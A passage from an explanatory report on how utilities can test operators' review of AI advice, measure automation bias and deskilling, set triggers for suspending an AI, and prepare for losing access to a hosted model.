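Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 seeded errors in a drill. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, because a reviewer who misses 14 percent of errors has roughly a 5 percent chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05). Statisticians call 14 percent the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. For *n* errors with no misses, it is:

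upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss in 20 seeded errors raises the upper limit on the reviewer's true miss rate from 14 to about 22 percent. If a reviewer catches 12 of the 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, too wide a range for ranking employees or deciding that a new screen design works. A utility needs about 80 seeded errors for each group it compares to have a good chance of distinguishing a 60 percent catch rate from an 80 percent one.

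A control room can combine results from several operators. If ten operators each catch all six errors in a test, the team has caught 60, and the upper limit on its average miss rate is about 5 percent. The limit for each individual operator is still 39 percent. The average may also hide an operator who misses far more than the others. If all ten saw the same six errors, the test covers only six situations.

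Small tests are still worth running because they can reveal a serious problem quickly. If four of five operators accept the plan with the missing outage, the utility can put the meter reading on the screen without running another 55 cases.

### Why a one-day trial can mislead

Even a large drill only measures how people behave at the time, and their behaviour changes as they get used to an AI. In a study by Stevenson (2018), which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites, judges at first changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi set out how to measure such changes. They define four effects, which the following invented results illustrate.

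| Operator's experience | Correct decisions today |
|---|---|
| Has never used the AI | 80% |
| Uses the AI for the first time | 88% |
| Has used the AI for six months and still has it | 84% |
| Used the AI for six months and has just lost it | 76% |

Here, the immediate effect, on first use, is a gain of 8 points. The habituation effect, from repeated use, is a loss of 4 points, so the global effect is a gain of 4. The skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it, is a loss of 4 points.

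A one-day trial with new users would show only the 8-point gain. It can also understate the AI's benefit if an unfamiliar screen slows operators down at first. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest a simpler display, or realistic practice before anyone uses the AI for real decisions.

The proposed experiment, a "stepped double wedge", randomly assigns people to different schedules. Some always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different times. On any later date, the researchers can compare new users, experienced users, people who have just lost the AI and people who have never had it.

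Few utilities have enough operators to run this design alone. Five test dates produce ten schedules, so a utility with ten operators would have one person on each, and the results would depend heavily on who got which schedule. In simulations of people who gradually came to rely on an algorithm, the design needed at least 175 to about 3,700 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than a simpler design, depending on how strongly past use affected them. The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that participants don't influence each other, which is unrealistic for operators who share a shift. Several utilities could pool their operators and assign whole control rooms to a schedule.

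The simpler design randomly gives each person the AI for some decisions and not for others. It needs fewer people, but they get less practice with the AI than they would in normal use, so it can miss part of the habituation effect.

Wang and Baiocchi's equations also imply that growing automation bias can improve average results. If an AI is right more than half the time, people who follow it more often will usually be right more often. The reviewer who catches 12 of 20 errors and refuses 49 of 980 good recommendations makes 943 correct decisions in 1,000, if every catch leads to the right action. If a year later the same person catches only 4 errors and refuses 10 good recommendations, the total rises to 974. A utility that tracked only average accuracy would conclude that the review had improved, even though the number of errors that get through had doubled from 8 to 16.

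A single control room can at least test the same operators before they start using the AI, after three months, and after a year. The AI would be on for half of each session and off for the other half. This wouldn't separate the AI's effect from other changes over the year, but it would show whether the catch rate is falling.

### When to suspend the AI

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to set thresholds for returning to non-AI methods but don't specify numbers. The triggers below are examples, and each utility would have to choose its own.

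| Trigger | First response | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing or a run is late | The operator stops using the advice | A new run succeeds and its inputs match the instruments |
| Inflow is higher than any in the training data | The water manager uses the official forecast alone | The flood is over and staff have compared the forecasts |
| One wrong recommendation could have caused serious harm | The operator suspends that use of the AI | A manager outside the shift accepts the investigation |
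| Six of the last 100 recommendations were wrong, when the usual number is two | The manager suspends that use of the AI | The AI passes a new test on past cases |
| The catch rate in drills falls below the agreed minimum | The manager adds a second reviewer or suspends the AI | Reviewers pass a new drill |

The fourth trigger rarely causes false alarms, but it can be slow to detect a rise in the error rate. If the AI's true error rate is still 2 percent, six or more errors in 100 recommendations will occur by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time. But if the rate has risen to 5 percent, the trigger has only a 38 percent chance of being met in the first 100 recommendations. A lower threshold would react faster but cause more needless suspensions. A single serious error should therefore be enough to suspend use of the AI, without waiting for a count.

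Suspending the AI should be easier than restarting it. The person on shift needs authority to stop using it immediately, without asking the manager who bought it or proving that it is wrong. Restarting can wait for evidence and for someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. The log should record when the AI is suspended and restarted, so that later analysis doesn't mix decisions made with and without it.

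The suspension order also has to specify what will replace the AI. At a dam, this could be the official forecast and the water control manual. In a transmission control room, it could be switching plans that engineers work out by hand. A treatment plant can return to laboratory tests and a dosing table if someone has kept the table up to date.

Suspending the AI doesn't automatically cancel actions already under way. If a dam has released half of a planned 6,000 acre-feet when the AI fails, the water manager should decide again using the official forecast. Until then, the operator should follow the last approved order unless there is immediate danger.

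### Whether people can still do the work

A fallback is useful only if people remember how to use it. Some of the best recent measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer, sometimes with an AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures done without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced the AI and the rest in the three months after. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The researchers didn't assign anyone at random, so differences in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop.

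A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After losing it |
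|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase. All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that never used the AI, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss or a gain. Together, the studies make some loss of skill plausible but don't establish how common or how large it is.

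Operators could be at greater risk than these doctors, who still examined every patient themselves while the AI ran. An operator who approves recommended doses or switching plans may go months without working one out themselves. But reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's get some practice every time.

A utility should test how well operators work without the AI before introducing it, so that it can detect any later loss of skill. It can then hold regular timed simulator sessions in which they plan a release or clear an overload by hand. Timing matters because operators who still reach the right answer, but take 40 minutes instead of 15, may act too late. Some sessions should start with the AI having failed halfway through a task, because operators then have to work out which of its earlier results they can still trust.

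### Losing a hosted model

A utility can also lose access to an AI that works well. Many language models run on their developer's computers, and customers use them over the internet. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

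The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

None of the performance triggers above would have given warning. A utility whose outage assistant depended on one of these models would have had to do without it for almost three weeks in early summer, when demand for air conditioning is rising. Its staff would have needed another way to search procedures and compare maintenance requests. A shift can get through one evening by postponing work, but not 19 evenings, so the utility should rehearse a loss that lasts weeks as well as one of an hour.

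A utility can switch quickly to another company's model only if it has already tested that model. The new model will make different mistakes, and operators who have learned to distrust the old one on solar forecasts may not know where the new one is weak. Until they have been through a drill with it, their old catch rate is a poor guide to how well they would review its advice. A smaller model on the utility's own computers, like the one in the Greek grid experiment, would keep running despite a similar order, though it might answer fewer questions correctly.
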